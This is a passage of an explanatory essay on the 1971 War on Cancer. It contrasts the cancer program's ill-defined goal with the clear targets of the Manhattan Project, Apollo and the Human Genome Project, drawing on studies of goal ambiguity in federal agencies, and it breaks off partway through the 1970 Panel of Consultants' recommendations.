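# The 1971 War on Cancer and the fate of megaprojects with ill-defined goals

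## What it means for a large public program to be finished

The War on Cancer is the popular name for the United States government's campaign against cancer, which began when President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. Its backers wanted a national effort like those that had built the atomic bomb and reached the Moon, and they described their aim as the conquest of cancer. In 1961, President John F. Kennedy had set the Moon program the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him safely home before the decade ended. The crew of Apollo 11 did that in July 1969, as the world watched. The campaign against cancer has had no comparable moment of completion, and neither Nixon nor Congress stated what result would show that the country had conquered the disease.

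Governments have launched some large programs with an end point that anyone could recognize and others with only a general direction. The issue has come up again with proposals for a government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI.

### Targets, purposes and proxies

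A *completion criterion* is a stated observation that would show that a program has done what its founders set it up to do. For Apollo, it was an astronaut returning alive to Earth after landing on the Moon. A goal can have a number and a date and still lack a completion criterion. *The Science of Moonshots* (Mohsin, 2026), an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, lists some programs that participants at a recent event imagined. One would fly a zero-emission passenger plane from Washington to London within ten years, and another would raise healthspan, the years that people live in good health, by 5% over ten years. The flight would be a clear completion criterion once someone had defined "zero-emission". The healthspan goal is harder to judge, because two honest statisticians with different definitions of good health could disagree about whether the program had met it.

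An *ill-defined goal* is a goal for which no agreed completion criterion exists. Anyone can propose a test for the conquest of cancer, such as a cure for most patients, or treatments that let people live with the disease into old age, but the goal stays ill-defined as long as the people who fund and judge the program would accept different tests. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that social policy normally has ill-defined goals. They contrasted the "tame" problems that science handles well with "wicked" policy problems, which nobody can definitively describe. They also argued that wicked problems have no stopping rule, so planners stop when time or money runs out, rather than when they reach a solution, as someone solving an equation does.

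A program's *purpose* is the wider benefit for which a government chose the target, such as winning a war or gaining prestige. Kennedy wanted to restore American standing after a run of Soviet firsts in space. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, recalled that Kennedy would have chosen a scientific spectacular on Earth over a Moon landing if anyone could have offered one as dramatic (Logsdon, 1970, *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers*). A program can hit its target without achieving its purpose, and purposes such as prestige are usually much harder to measure than targets.

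A *proxy measure* is a quantity that people track in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. Cancer deaths per 100,000 people is one, and money can become another. *Does Science Policy Matter?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the interested public treats a larger cancer research budget as a proxy for progress against cancer, although a budget measures only effort.

### Four questions to put to a program

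Four questions bring out whether a program has a completion criterion and how much depends on it:

1. What observation would count as success?
2. Who judges whether it has happened?
3. By what date?
4. What happens to the program afterward?

Kennedy's target settles the first and third questions. The second hardly arose for Apollo, because the Soviet Union could follow the landing for itself and no judge was needed. It matters far more when success depends on a definition, as with healthspan, and most of all when the judge is the agency that receives the money. Kennedy's target left the fourth question open, which can be awkward for a successful organization, because finishing the job removes its best argument for next year's budget. "The conquest of cancer" settles none of the four. A program with such a goal never has to be declared finished, so Congress has no natural occasion to decide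 whether to close, renew or redirect it.

### Nelson's question about the Moon and the ghetto

The Apollo 11 landing made it seem that the country could solve its other problems if it had the will. That week the *New York Times* columnist Tom Wicker, whom Logsdon quotes, wrote that the same concentration of effort and control might bring similar success in "some useful earthly project." Shortly before the launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy had led a protest march of poor Black families and told NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, that the money would be better spent on feeding people. Paine replied that poverty made Apollo "look like child's play," as Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon* recounts.

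In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson turned this exchange into a research question by asking why a country that can reach the Moon cannot solve the problems of its poor city neighborhoods. He accepted that politics was part of the answer, but he thought a lack of will and money could not be all of it, because nobody had a reliable method to apply even if there were more of both. Engineers could largely solve Apollo's problem among themselves, while nobody had comparable knowledge of how to make a bad school good.

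Nelson spent decades on the puzzle and later restated it as one of uneven progress. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) contrasts the great advances against once-deadly diseases with the small progress in how people educate children. *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (Nelson, 2002) gives a fuller explanation, using "know-how" to cover everything from written procedures to the skills of a surgical team. Nelson observed that the fields that advance fast all seem to be closely connected to a strong applied science. That science helps inventors see some way past current practice, so they waste less effort on dead ends. It also gives them quick and cheap tests, such as a wind tunnel for a wing or a pilot plant for a chemical process, before anyone builds the full-scale version.

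Even so, Nelson held that the final test always comes in actual use. A field can improve steadily, even where the underlying science is weak, if people can try variations, tell which ones work better and copy those. His argument bears on completion criteria, though he did not put it in those terms, because practitioners who cannot agree on what "better" looks like cannot learn much from their own trials.

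Cancer does not fit neatly into this scheme. Medicine as a whole is one of Nelson's success stories, but he named breast cancer as an illness that had defied continuing efforts, and the slides titled *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how* put infectious diseases and many cancers on opposite sides of the divide. Logsdon used different criteria. He thought that the "Apollo approach" would fail wherever the goal required deep changes in people's behavior, and that leaders should attempt it only when they could already judge the goal feasible. Kennedy could get a dependable answer on feasibility because he was asking about rockets. Most cancer research would meet Logsdon's first condition, since it deals with tumors rather than behavior, but it would have failed the feasibility condition, and on that point he and Nelson agree.

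A clear goal is therefore of limited use without the knowledge to reach it. Mohsin's example is the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate the entire human brain on a computer, spent €1 billion over ten years and ended in 2023 without doing so. That goal may have been less clear than it sounds, since it leaves open how faithful the simulation would have to be. But a goal does not strictly have to be feasible at the start. Mohsin notes that the Human Genome Project began without the technology it needed and spent its early effort on getting it.

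### Vague goals in federal agencies

Writers on bureaucracy had long asserted that government agencies have vague goals and suffer for it. Hardly anyone had tested this on a large sample until Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey, two scholars of public administration, measured goal ambiguity in 115 US federal agencies. *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies* (Chun and Rainey 2005) defines goal ambiguity as the leeway that an organization's goals allow for interpretation, and divides it into four dimensions. The difficulty of comprehending an agency's mission did not show the relations to agency characteristics that the other three dimensions did. *The Political Environment of Public Organizations* (Lee 2006), which uses the same dataset, explains how those three were measured.

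| Dimension | Where the leeway lies | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Turning the mission into instructions for action | Pages of rules the agency issued, divided by pages of statute it administers |
| Evaluative | Judging progress toward the mission | Share of the agency's performance indicators that are subjective or count workload instead of results |
| Priority | Choosing among several goals | Number of long-term goals and annual targets, combined into one score |

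Evaluative ambiguity comes closest to a missing completion criterion, and its measure has the best outside support. Among 24 agencies whose plans government auditors had graded for clarity, those with less clear plans tended to score higher on evaluative ambiguity (a correlation of 0.52). The directive measure is less reliable because it assumes that a vague law forces an agency to write many rules. Lee points out that administrators may prefer to leave a vague law alone because uncertainty gives them more power. The measure would score such an agency as having clear directions.

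In *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, Chun and Rainey (2005) then compared the scores with a survey of federal employees from 2000, which provided measures of managerial effectiveness, customer service orientation, productivity and work quality. Agencies with higher directive or evaluative ambiguity did worse on all four. Greater priority ambiguity was associated with lower managerial effectiveness. The ambiguity scores came from documents and the performance scores from staff, so employees' general dissatisfaction could not by itself have produced the pattern. However, employees' opinions of their agency are an indirect measure of what it achieves for the public.

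A later study with more objective measures, Jung's *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies* (2009), examined 767 federal programs and 97 agencies and found that vague targets, timelines and means of evaluation were all associated with lower performance. Part of this result comes from how performance was measured. The White House system that rated the programs scored them partly on whether they had a few specific long-term goals focused on outcomes, so vague programs lost points for vagueness itself. Jung's measure for agencies, the rate at which they achieved their programs' goals, has a milder form of the same problem. Jung also reports that almost all empirical work before Chun and Rainey's had failed to support the theory. Rainey supervised both Lee's and Jung's dissertations, so much of the favorable evidence comes from one research group.

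None of this shows that vague goals cause poor performance, because a hard problem could cause both. Lee recounts that, among the same 115 agencies, those with more complex policy problems had higher directive and evaluative ambiguity. Legislators who understand a problem poorly cannot write detailed instructions for dealing with it, and an agency that does not know what causes what cannot say which outcomes to expect. Such an agency would probably struggle even with a clearly worded mission. Poor performance could also make goals vaguer, if managers with poor results turn to measuring workload instead, or if a troubled agency draws political attention and acquires new goals along with it. Lee did find that agencies that received more attention from Congress, the president and the media had higher evaluative and priority ambiguity. Chun and Rainey's statistical controls help separate the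 effect of vague goals from that of hard problems to the extent that they capture how hard an agency's work is, but they do little to rule out reverse causation.

Politicians tend to set exact targets for problems that engineers already half understand, so a comparison of Apollo with the War on Cancer may credit Apollo's target for success that was due to existing knowledge. Evidence about most federal agencies also applies only loosely to a program that promises a victory, because most agencies are not supposed to finish. Nobody expects the Social Security Administration, for example, to complete its work.

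### What a missing end point can change

When a program promises an end, how clearly that end is defined may affect the program's budget, accountability and perceived success. A program with a completion criterion has a cost to finish, which critics can attack and supporters can defend. Without one, no amount is clearly enough or too much, and people may start to treat the size of the budget as a measure of progress. Accountability depends on being able to tell when the program has failed. If no date or observation can show failure, overseers have to rely on proxy measures, which carry their own risks. *Exploring performance paradox in public organizations*, a study of 47 Korean agencies, addresses scholars' worry that the side effects of numerical indicators might outweigh their benefits.

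A program's perceived success can be entirely separate from its benefit to society. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* examines whether large public commitments to science have produced proportionally large benefits for society. That question is about purpose, and it remains open even for Apollo. Logsdon reports that the budget director and the chief economic adviser both told Kennedy the money would do more good elsewhere, and the landing did not prove them wrong. People count Apollo as a success because it did what Kennedy said it would do. A program with an ill-defined goal cannot be judged a success on that basis, however much good it does.

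There are still reasonable arguments for leaving a goal vague. Lee describes Congress as a collection of separate interests that send agencies conflicting signals, which makes it politically rational for managers to build agreement on means and resources without ever settling the ends. Cancer research suits this approach because a virologist, a surgeon and a bereaved family can all support a larger budget while expecting quite different things from it. A precise target would expose their disagreements. It might also commit the program to the wrong line of research when nobody knows which line is right.

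Apollo's history weakens this argument somewhat. By Logsdon's account, Vice President Lyndon Johnson and NASA's administrator, James Webb, shaped the program to keep the support of the existing aerospace constituency and build a larger one. Supporters could want the Moon landing for prestige, for military security or for the business it would bring to industry, while the target stayed exact. A coalition can apparently accept a precise target if its members are free to differ over its purpose. But the target must be both achievable and large enough to satisfy everyone, and cancer research probably had no such target in 1971. A cure for one rare tumor would have been exact enough, but it would not have held together a coalition that wanted to conquer cancer.

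## The atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the human genome as targets

People who ask for a new moonshot usually have the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Human Genome Project in mind, and Mohsin credits all three with a goal that anyone can define. That is almost entirely true of the bomb and the landing, but geneticists had to define a "finished" genome before anyone could say whether they had one. Because all three programs reached their targets, they can't show how often a clear target leads to success, but they do show which decisions such a target can settle and which it leaves open.

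### A practical military weapon

In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber lectured to about 50 colleagues at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the atomic bombs. He began with the project's aim, which was "to produce a practical military weapon" that drew its energy from a chain reaction of splitting atoms, as Spivey (2023) recounts in *The Los Alamos Primer*. This gave the scientists a way to tell when they had finished, because a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. To be "practical", the weapon also had to be something an aircraft could carry. Serber gave no date, but the end of the war was in effect the deadline, and nobody knew when that would be.

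The scientists knew what they had to build but did not yet know how. They had two possible explosives, enriched uranium from Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium from reactors at Hanford in Washington State. For both, they first favored a gun design, in which a charge fires one piece of material into another so that together they can sustain a chain reaction. Gun assembly looked simpler and far more certain than the alternatives, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). The plutonium version was code-named Thin Man and the uranium version Little Boy.

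Thin Man, the plutonium gun bomb, failed because of a property of plutonium that nobody could measure in 1943, when perhaps a microgram of the metal existed. Plutonium that stays in a reactor picks up extra neutrons, and some of it becomes plutonium-240, a heavier form whose atoms split spontaneously. Neutrons from those atoms would start the chain reaction too early, and the bomb's two pieces of plutonium would melt before they came together. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of this, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In the spring of 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè measured plutonium from a reactor and found spontaneous fission at five times the expected rate. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) describes the shock at Los Alamos, where the physicist Wilson was already calling some of the laboratory's other basic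 measurements "a disgrace." The project gave up on the plutonium gun on July 17, 1944.

That left Hanford producing plutonium that no workable bomb design could use. The only remaining option was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once, fast enough to keep stray neutrons from starting the chain reaction too early. Los Alamos had not mastered this method, and its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, reorganized the laboratory around it. According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office of scientific information, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expected implosion weapons in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well. He was surer of a uranium gun bomb by August 1, 1945, with one or two more by the end of that year.

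On July 16, 1945, the scientists exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert, in a test Oppenheimer named Trinity. It proved only the implosion design. Los Alamos trusted the gun-type uranium bomb enough to send it into combat without a full test, and an American aircraft dropped it on Hiroshima on August 6. Three days later, another dropped Fat Man, a weapon version of the Trinity device, on Nagasaki. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* gives the dates of both bombings.

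The project therefore had a clear target for more than a year before its scientists learned that half of the plan would not work. This complicates the idea that governments should set exact targets only when the science is already known. The scientists at Los Alamos could, however, find out quickly that a design was wrong. Segrè's measurements, the kind of cheap early test that Nelson found in fast-moving fields, ruled out Thin Man before anyone had built one. The project also had a second explosive and a second design to fall back on, and enough money to pursue them in parallel.

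### The bomb after Germany's surrender

The United States began its bomb project out of fear of a German bomb, and the early backers thought of their weapon as a deterrent. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) that the fear was mistaken. Germany explored building a bomb but never committed the resources for a real production program. By the summer of 1944, Groves and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, agreed that Germany might well surrender within a year, which would make Japan the probable target. Germany surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before the Trinity test, and work on the bomb continued. Some of the project's scientists at the University of Chicago tried to start a discussion of the change, but those in power never took their proposals seriously.

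The original purpose, deterring a German bomb, had an easily observed end point in Germany's surrender. But nobody had made Germany's defeat a condition for stopping, and the target was not tied to a particular enemy. Wellerstein also argues that the government had by then invested so much that its most senior planners could hardly ask whether to finish. A precise target may have made it easier to continue, because everyone at Los Alamos could see how close they were and keep working without asking what the bomb was for.

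The bombs worked, but it is much harder to establish whether they served their new purpose of ending the war with Japan. Historians still debate how much the bombs contributed to Japan's surrender, and Wellerstein thinks there are good reasons to believe the war would have ended fairly soon without them.

The bomb project's clear target did not hold down its cost or give Congress much control over the spending. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the government's wartime research, told President Franklin Roosevelt that the bomb would cost about $400 million, but it cost some $2 billion. Bush had advised Roosevelt that defending the spending before an appropriations committee would ruin the secrecy, so Congress could not object to the overrun. Officials turned away members who asked about the project, and later let in a small group who were expected to approve the money and keep their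 colleagues quiet. Most members could not use the target to oversee the project because they did not know what it was.

The project's leaders also had little idea of what should follow. A small committee began to consider postwar questions in May 1945, but the country still had no coherent policy on atomic energy when the war ended. The expensive wartime plants declined until the late 1940s. After that, the government expanded its nuclear complex to several times the size anyone had expected during the war.

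In 2012 Wellerstein set up an automatic search for news stories that mentioned the Manhattan Project, and found that almost every day someone was calling for a new one, whether for renewable energy, autism or cancer. *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2012) warns that the original looks like a safe model in hindsight only because it "worked." He argues that success was unlikely when the government began to spend heavily on the bomb, and that the work proved much harder than the scientists had estimated.

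It is hard to say how long the odds were. Spivey describes the physicists of 1943 as highly confident that they could build a bomb, and they were right about most of the physics. But they were also confident about plutonium, and their preferred design for it failed. The fivefold overrun is good evidence that the planners underestimated the difficulty, but less direct evidence that they were likely to fail. One success is not enough to establish the odds, though Wellerstein's main point does not depend on an exact figure. A planner who copies the Manhattan Project needs to know about similar gambles that failed, which people rarely cite.

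### The clauses of Kennedy's target

President Kennedy's target for the Moon was more exact than Serber's for the bomb, but it came from a vaguer request. In April 1961, days after the Soviet Union put the first human in space, Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson for a space program that promised dramatic results and in which the United States could win. Johnson's *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961) proposed "leadership" in space as the goal and a Moon landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project in which the country could beat the Soviets.

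NASA had first estimated 1967 for a Moon landing. That date may have appealed to officials because they expected a Soviet space spectacular for the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution. NASA's administrator, James Webb, knew how often spaceflight schedules slipped. According to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*, he suggested that the president instead promise a landing by the end of the decade, which gave NASA two more years to solve any problems.

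On May 25, 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the nation to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth" before the decade was out. In the same part of the speech, reprinted in NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, he also requested money for a nuclear rocket, communications satellites and weather satellites, but set no deadlines for them.

Almost every word of the main target set a requirement for the engineers. The target specified a man, so a robot probe would not count, and NASA had to protect a crew from radiation and keep them alive for more than a week. He had to land, so NASA had to go beyond its existing plan for Apollo, which was to fly around the Moon, and learn whether the surface would bear a spacecraft's weight. He also had to return, so the mission needed fuel and engines for the journey home, which made the whole vehicle heavier.

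The deadline then helped decide how to get there. NASA's *60 years ago* describes three methods that the agency considered:

- In direct ascent, a single enormous rocket would send a large spacecraft straight to the Moon's surface and back. It needed a new rocket, Nova, with nearly twice the thrust of the Saturn V that eventually flew.
- In Earth orbit rendezvous, several smaller rockets would launch the parts of that large spacecraft, and astronauts would assemble them near Earth.
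- In lunar orbit rendezvous, a small lander would take two astronauts down from a main craft circling the Moon and then rejoin it for the trip home.

Most engineers agreed that Nova would take too long. Wernher von Braun, who led NASA's rocket center in Alabama, at first preferred assembly in Earth orbit, partly because it would let him build the space station he had always wanted. John Houbolt, an engineer at another center, campaigned for the small lander and eventually went over his superiors' heads. Von Braun changed his mind in June 1962. That month NASA's senior managers chose lunar orbit rendezvous as the method with the best chance of a landing before the end of the decade. A space station might have been more useful in the long run, but the target did not include one, which gave the managers a reason to leave it out that von Braun could accept.

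The safe return and the deadline in Kennedy's target also conflicted. If the lander failed to rejoin the main craft, its crew would be stranded about 240,000 miles from Earth with no chance of rescue. Kennedy had not said how much risk was acceptable, so NASA had to weigh the danger to the crew against the deadline.

The target also shaped Kennedy's request for money. He asked for $531 million in the first year and estimated that another $7 billion to $9 billion would be needed over the next five. He told Congress that it would be better not to go at all than to go only halfway. This argument works only for a program with a definite end, because a rocket that got halfway to the Moon would have been an obvious failure, while half the money for cancer research might still buy some useful knowledge.

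### The Cabinet Room, November 1962

Eighteen months later, Kennedy and Webb turned out to disagree about the program's purpose. Brainerd Holmes, the head of NASA's manned flights, wanted more than $400 million extra for the current year. Webb had refused to ask for the money or take it from other NASA programs, and Holmes had complained to the press. On November 21, 1962, Kennedy called his space and budget officials to the White House and taped most of the discussion.

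*Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* begins with Kennedy trying to find out what about $440 million in extra money would buy. Holmes thought it could bring the landing forward from October 1967 to May of that year. Webb doubted that it would save much time, and added that the schedule Holmes feared would slip had never been official. Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, warned that nearly every NASA program had ended up costing two to three times its first estimate, and that Mercury, the first American program to put astronauts in space, had taken 39 months instead of the planned 18 to 24. This was a more definite argument than most agencies can have about their budgets, because the officials all understood that they were disagreeing about how many months the money would save.

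Kennedy then asked Webb whether the Moon landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb replied that it was only one of the top priorities. Kennedy told him that it was the top priority, and that other programs could slip by six or nine months without serious harm. He said that the Soviet Union had made space a test of the two systems, and that coming second to the Moon would be "like being second any time." Otherwise, he said, the government should not be spending so much, "because I'm not that interested in space." He remarked at one point that there were plenty of other things to find out about, such as cancer.

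Webb wanted the aim to be "preeminence in space." Kennedy objected that the government had been claiming preeminence for five years and nobody believed it, because the Soviets had the bigger rocket. American scientists might be ahead in other respects, but the public had not noticed, whereas a Moon landing would be evidence anyone could understand.

Webb resisted for several reasons. He told Kennedy that it was uncertain whether people could live in weightlessness long enough to reach the Moon, and that failing at a "number-one priority" would be a political vulnerability. An exact promise makes failure easy to see, which gives the head of an agency a reason to avoid making one. He also warned that he would lose support for the program among "the brainy people in industry and in the universities." Kennedy interrupted to ask who these people were, and pointed out that they were not paying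 for it.

The dispute was also technical. Webb argued that Apollo depended on research outside the program. The Centaur rocket, for instance, was meant for robot probes, but it would give NASA its first experience with liquid hydrogen, the fuel for the Moon rocket's upper stages. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, said that nobody knew what the lunar surface was like, so research that could prevent a disaster there needed the highest priority, but that the president could give research unconnected to the landing whatever priority he liked. Kennedy accepted a similar rule, that programs essential to the landing were justified and the rest were secondary.

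Webb answered on November 30 in a letter that NASA has since published. He made preeminence "in all important aspects" of space the objective and listed what that would take, from solar physics to launching vehicles on time. He claimed an American lead in some fields and conceded a Soviet lead in others. So preeminence meant something, and experts could have judged it field by field. But the list was long, and a lead in any field could disappear with the next Soviet launch. Webb wrote that the landing alone would not give the country the position it wanted.

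In NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, the historian Dwayne Day concludes that Kennedy came to agree with Webb on all his major points. Kennedy added no money and did not speed up the schedule, and by the summer of 1963 he was publicly calling for preeminence himself. Webb got the official wording he wanted, but most of the money was still to go to Kennedy's target. Webb's letter sought $6.2 billion for NASA in the following year, and about three quarters of that, $4.6 billion, was for the manned lunar landing. With so little left over, Webb may have needed a broader aim to protect the rest of NASA's work.

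### How Apollo met its date and ended

The argument over money mattered less than a change in testing. George Mueller replaced Holmes in 1963 and calculated that at the current pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. He cut the number of test flights rather than ask for more money. NASA would test all the parts of a rocket together on a single flight instead of adding them one flight at a time. It had planned six uncrewed flights of the Saturn V and flew two. Day doubts that extra money in 1962 would have changed the date of the landing, because technical problems that money could not solve delayed the lander until the summer of 1969.

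The deadline made the shortfall visible six years in advance. If NASA's only goal had been preeminence, with no date attached, Mueller would have had a weaker case for such a drastic change. The program still nearly missed the deadline. A launch pad fire that killed three astronauts in January 1967 set the schedule back by more than a year, and the first landing came only five months before the end of 1969.

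Kennedy's reasons for going to the Moon changed more than the target did. When he met Webb in November 1962, the government had no solid evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to land anyone on the Moon, and the Soviets had not committed to doing so. So in both the bomb project and the early years of Apollo, American leaders were competing with a rival that was not fully pursuing the same goal. In a recording released by the JFK Library (2011), Kennedy worried in September 1963 that without a military use the program would look like "a stunt." That month he proposed at the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together. A joint landing would have met the target he gave Congress, but not the aim of beating the Soviets.

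The United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. Webb had first told Congress that it would cost between $20 billion and $40 billion, and at the 1962 meeting he had promised to stay under $20 billion. Annual spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. After six landings, NASA stated in its 1973 budget proposal that the program had accomplished its objectives and needed no further funds, which is very rare for a government program. NASA continued with a much smaller budget, but it never reached a point at which it could report that it had achieved preeminence.

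### Dulbecco's proposal

The atomic bomb and Moon landing programs built machines, but the Human Genome Project is the best evidence that biology sometimes allows equally definite targets. Renato Dulbecco, a cancer researcher who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on viruses that cause tumors, made one of the earliest public calls for the project.

Dulbecco published his proposal in *Science* in March 1986, a little over 14 years after Nixon signed the National Cancer Act. *A Turning Point in Cancer Research* (Dulbecco, 1986) argues that studying viruses could take the field little further. Viruses are easy to work with because they have few genes, and they had led researchers to oncogenes, which can start a cell on the way to cancer. But natural cancers develop slowly through many stages, and scientists understood little about the later ones. Parts of the same tumor could also behave quite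 differently, which made it hard to study the tumor's genes one at a time.

Dulbecco wrote that researchers could either keep looking for the important genes piece by piece or sequence the entire genome of one species. He favored sequencing a whole genome and thought it should be the human one, because the genetics of cancer seemed to differ between species. With the sequence, scientists could make a probe for every gene and see which genes were active in individual cancer cells. He compared the effort to the conquest of space. He estimated that laboratories might finish the main task in about five years if they could sequence 50 times faster.

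Many biologists were unconvinced. David Baltimore, another Nobel laureate, feared that the project would drain money and talent from smaller work, and others complained that the technology was not ready. Time's *The Gene Hunt* credits a February 1988 report by the National Research Council with turning opinion around. The report, which The Scientist's *NAS Report* describes as a strong call for an immediate large-scale program, recommended separate funding of about $200 million a year for 15 years. According to The Cancer Letter (2001), one scientist who had attended the first meeting on the project at the National Institutes of Health later said it was good that nobody in Congress had asked whether the researchers knew how to do it, and compared their position to NASA's when Kennedy set his deadline. Sequencing did have one advantage over most medical research, because laboratories could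 measure its speed and cost and so tell whether they were getting closer to the goal.

### What counted as finished

As a completion criterion, "sequence the human genome" leaves open how complete and accurate the sequence must be. The genome has about three billion letters, and every method of reading them produces errors. Some stretches repeat the same pattern so many times that laboratories in the 1990s could not put the pieces in order. The project could not have finished if it had required every letter without errors, but it could have claimed success at almost any time if any rough version had been enough.

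The project, which formally began in 1990 and was planned to last 15 years, dealt with this by adopting numerical standards. A finished stretch of sequence could have no more than one error in 10,000 letters, and the goal was to bring 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome up to that level. The scientists and agencies who ran the project chose the standards they themselves had to meet, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. But the data were public, so any competent laboratory could check the work by sequencing a stretch again and counting the errors.

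The standards mattered almost immediately, because they let people see that the work was unfinished when politicians celebrated as though it were over. On June 26, 2000, President Bill Clinton announced a first survey of the genome at the White House, with the leaders of the public project and of Celera, a private company racing it. The public project had a working draft, which its scientists published the following February. The draft covered about 90% of the genome, with roughly one error in every 1,000 letters and more than 150,000 gaps, and only 28% of it had reached the finished standard.

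In April 2003 the project announced that it had finished, more than two years ahead of its original schedule. Its sequence covered 99% of the gene-containing part of the genome at the required accuracy, with fewer than 400 gaps. The project had cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, slightly less than planned. Of the three programs, only this one cost less than its early estimate, so a program with a clear target can evidently either greatly exceed its estimate or stay within it.

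Even then, about 8% of the genome was missing, mostly the highly repetitive stretches that the standard had left out. In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the first gapless human sequence, using newer machines that read much longer pieces of DNA at once. It added nearly 200 million letters. The cells they used had no Y chromosome, and a complete Y sequence followed in 2023.

The project had met the standard it set, which excluded regions that nobody could yet read, so it would be unfair to call the 2003 announcement false. But the public heard that scientists had completed the human genome, and most people would not have guessed that "complete" had a technical meaning. Leaving the hardest part out of the definition can make a target achievable, but this is honest only if the people who announce the result explain what they left out.

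### The sequence and the cure

At the White House in 2000, Clinton said it was conceivable that the grandchildren of people then alive would know cancer only as a constellation of stars. But the genome project was responsible only for the sequence. For patients to benefit, scientists would still have to use the sequence to find the genes that drive tumors, learn what those genes do, design drugs against them and show in trials that the drugs help. Much of the project's success came from its narrow target. It had to describe something that already existed, not change what happens inside a patient, as a cure for cancer would.

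Melanoma, a skin cancer, shows how much work remained. In 2002 researchers at Britain's Sanger Institute used the new genome data to search tumors for mutations and found that many melanomas have the same fault in a gene called BRAF. Drug companies developed medicines that block the faulty protein, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first, vemurafenib, in 2011. It shrank many patients' tumors and prolonged lives, but most of those tumors became resistant, often within a year. The sequence had helped as Dulbecco hoped, but patients with advanced melanoma still had no cure.

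Dulbecco later judged that the project had proved its worth in the discovery of disease genes. In Scientific American's *From Genome to Cancer* he recalled that one of his overriding goals in 1986 had been to find the genes involved in cancer, which he hoped would lead to new research tools and ultimately to new therapies. His original article had gone further and raised the possibility of a general cure, but only if the later stages of all cancers turned out to have features in common. Researchers have since sequenced thousands of tumors and found some genes that many cancers share, but also combinations of mutations that differ from patient to patient and even between parts of one tumor. The genome project could succeed completely whether or not all cancers shared late-stage features, because Dulbecco had made only the cure depend on them.

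## How the conquest of cancer became law, 1969 to 1971

Mary Lasker asked the government to find a cure for cancer sixteen years before Dulbecco called for sequencing the human genome as a step toward one. Lasker was a wealthy philanthropist whose husband, the advertising executive Albert Lasker, had died of cancer in 1952. The National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars* describes how the couple took over a small charity run by doctors, renamed it the American Cancer Society and used modern advertising to raise money for research. They also pressed Congress to spend more on the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that studies cancer. The NCI's funding grew from $1.75 million in 1946 to $110 million in 1961.

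By the late 1960s federal money for medical research was growing more slowly, and Lasker had lost her most powerful allies in Congress and the White House. *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) traces her next campaign partly to a 1968 book by a doctor named Solomon Garb, *Cure for Cancer: A National Goal*. Garb thought that the space program had benefited enormously from a clearly defined goal, and he wanted the country to adopt a cure for cancer as a similar goal. But putting a person into orbit is a single event, whereas doctors could distinguish nearly a hundred varieties of cancer, so a "cure for cancer" might mean a treatment for one of them, for most or for all.

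On December 9, 1969, less than five months after Apollo 11, a committee that Lasker had founded ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Its headline was "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." In the text, Lasker's lobbyist Luke Quinn reminded the president that cancer had killed 318,000 Americans the year before. He quoted Sidney Farber, a Boston cancer specialist, as saying "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Farber said the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into the Moon landing. The committee proposed trying to conquer cancer by 1976, America's 200th birthday.

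Farber had some grounds for optimism because he had produced remissions in children with acute leukemia. Before there were drugs for the disease, these children typically lived about four months. By the early 1970s, half the children at many clinics were living three years or more. KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50* describes how stories of these children encouraged hope during the 1960s. But leukemia is a cancer of the blood-forming cells, and almost 90% of human cancers were carcinomas, which are solid tumors of the body's linings and glands. The main treatment for most solid tumors was still surgery, which worked best before the cancer had spread.

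### The Panel of Consultants

Lasker also lobbied Ralph Yarborough, a Texas Democrat who chaired the Senate committee responsible for health. Experts had once told Yarborough that $1 billion a year would be enough to find the cause and cure of cancer within a decade, and he wanted to find a way to spend it. In April 1970 the Senate approved his Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer. Half of its 26 members were doctors and scientists, and the rest were lay people. Lasker had the largest say in choosing them, and she included Republican businessmen who might win over the Nixon administration. One was the chairman, Benno Schmidt, a New York investor who also chaired the board of a cancer hospital. The staff director, Robert Sweek, came from the Atomic Energy Commission, where he had managed a nuclear reactor program. He gave the head of the NCI a copy of the reactor's ten-volume plan.

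The panel reported on December 4, 1970, and made three recommendations:

- **A new agency.** A National Cancer Authority would absorb the NCI and leave the NIH. By law, its mission would be "the conquest of cancer at the earliest possible time."
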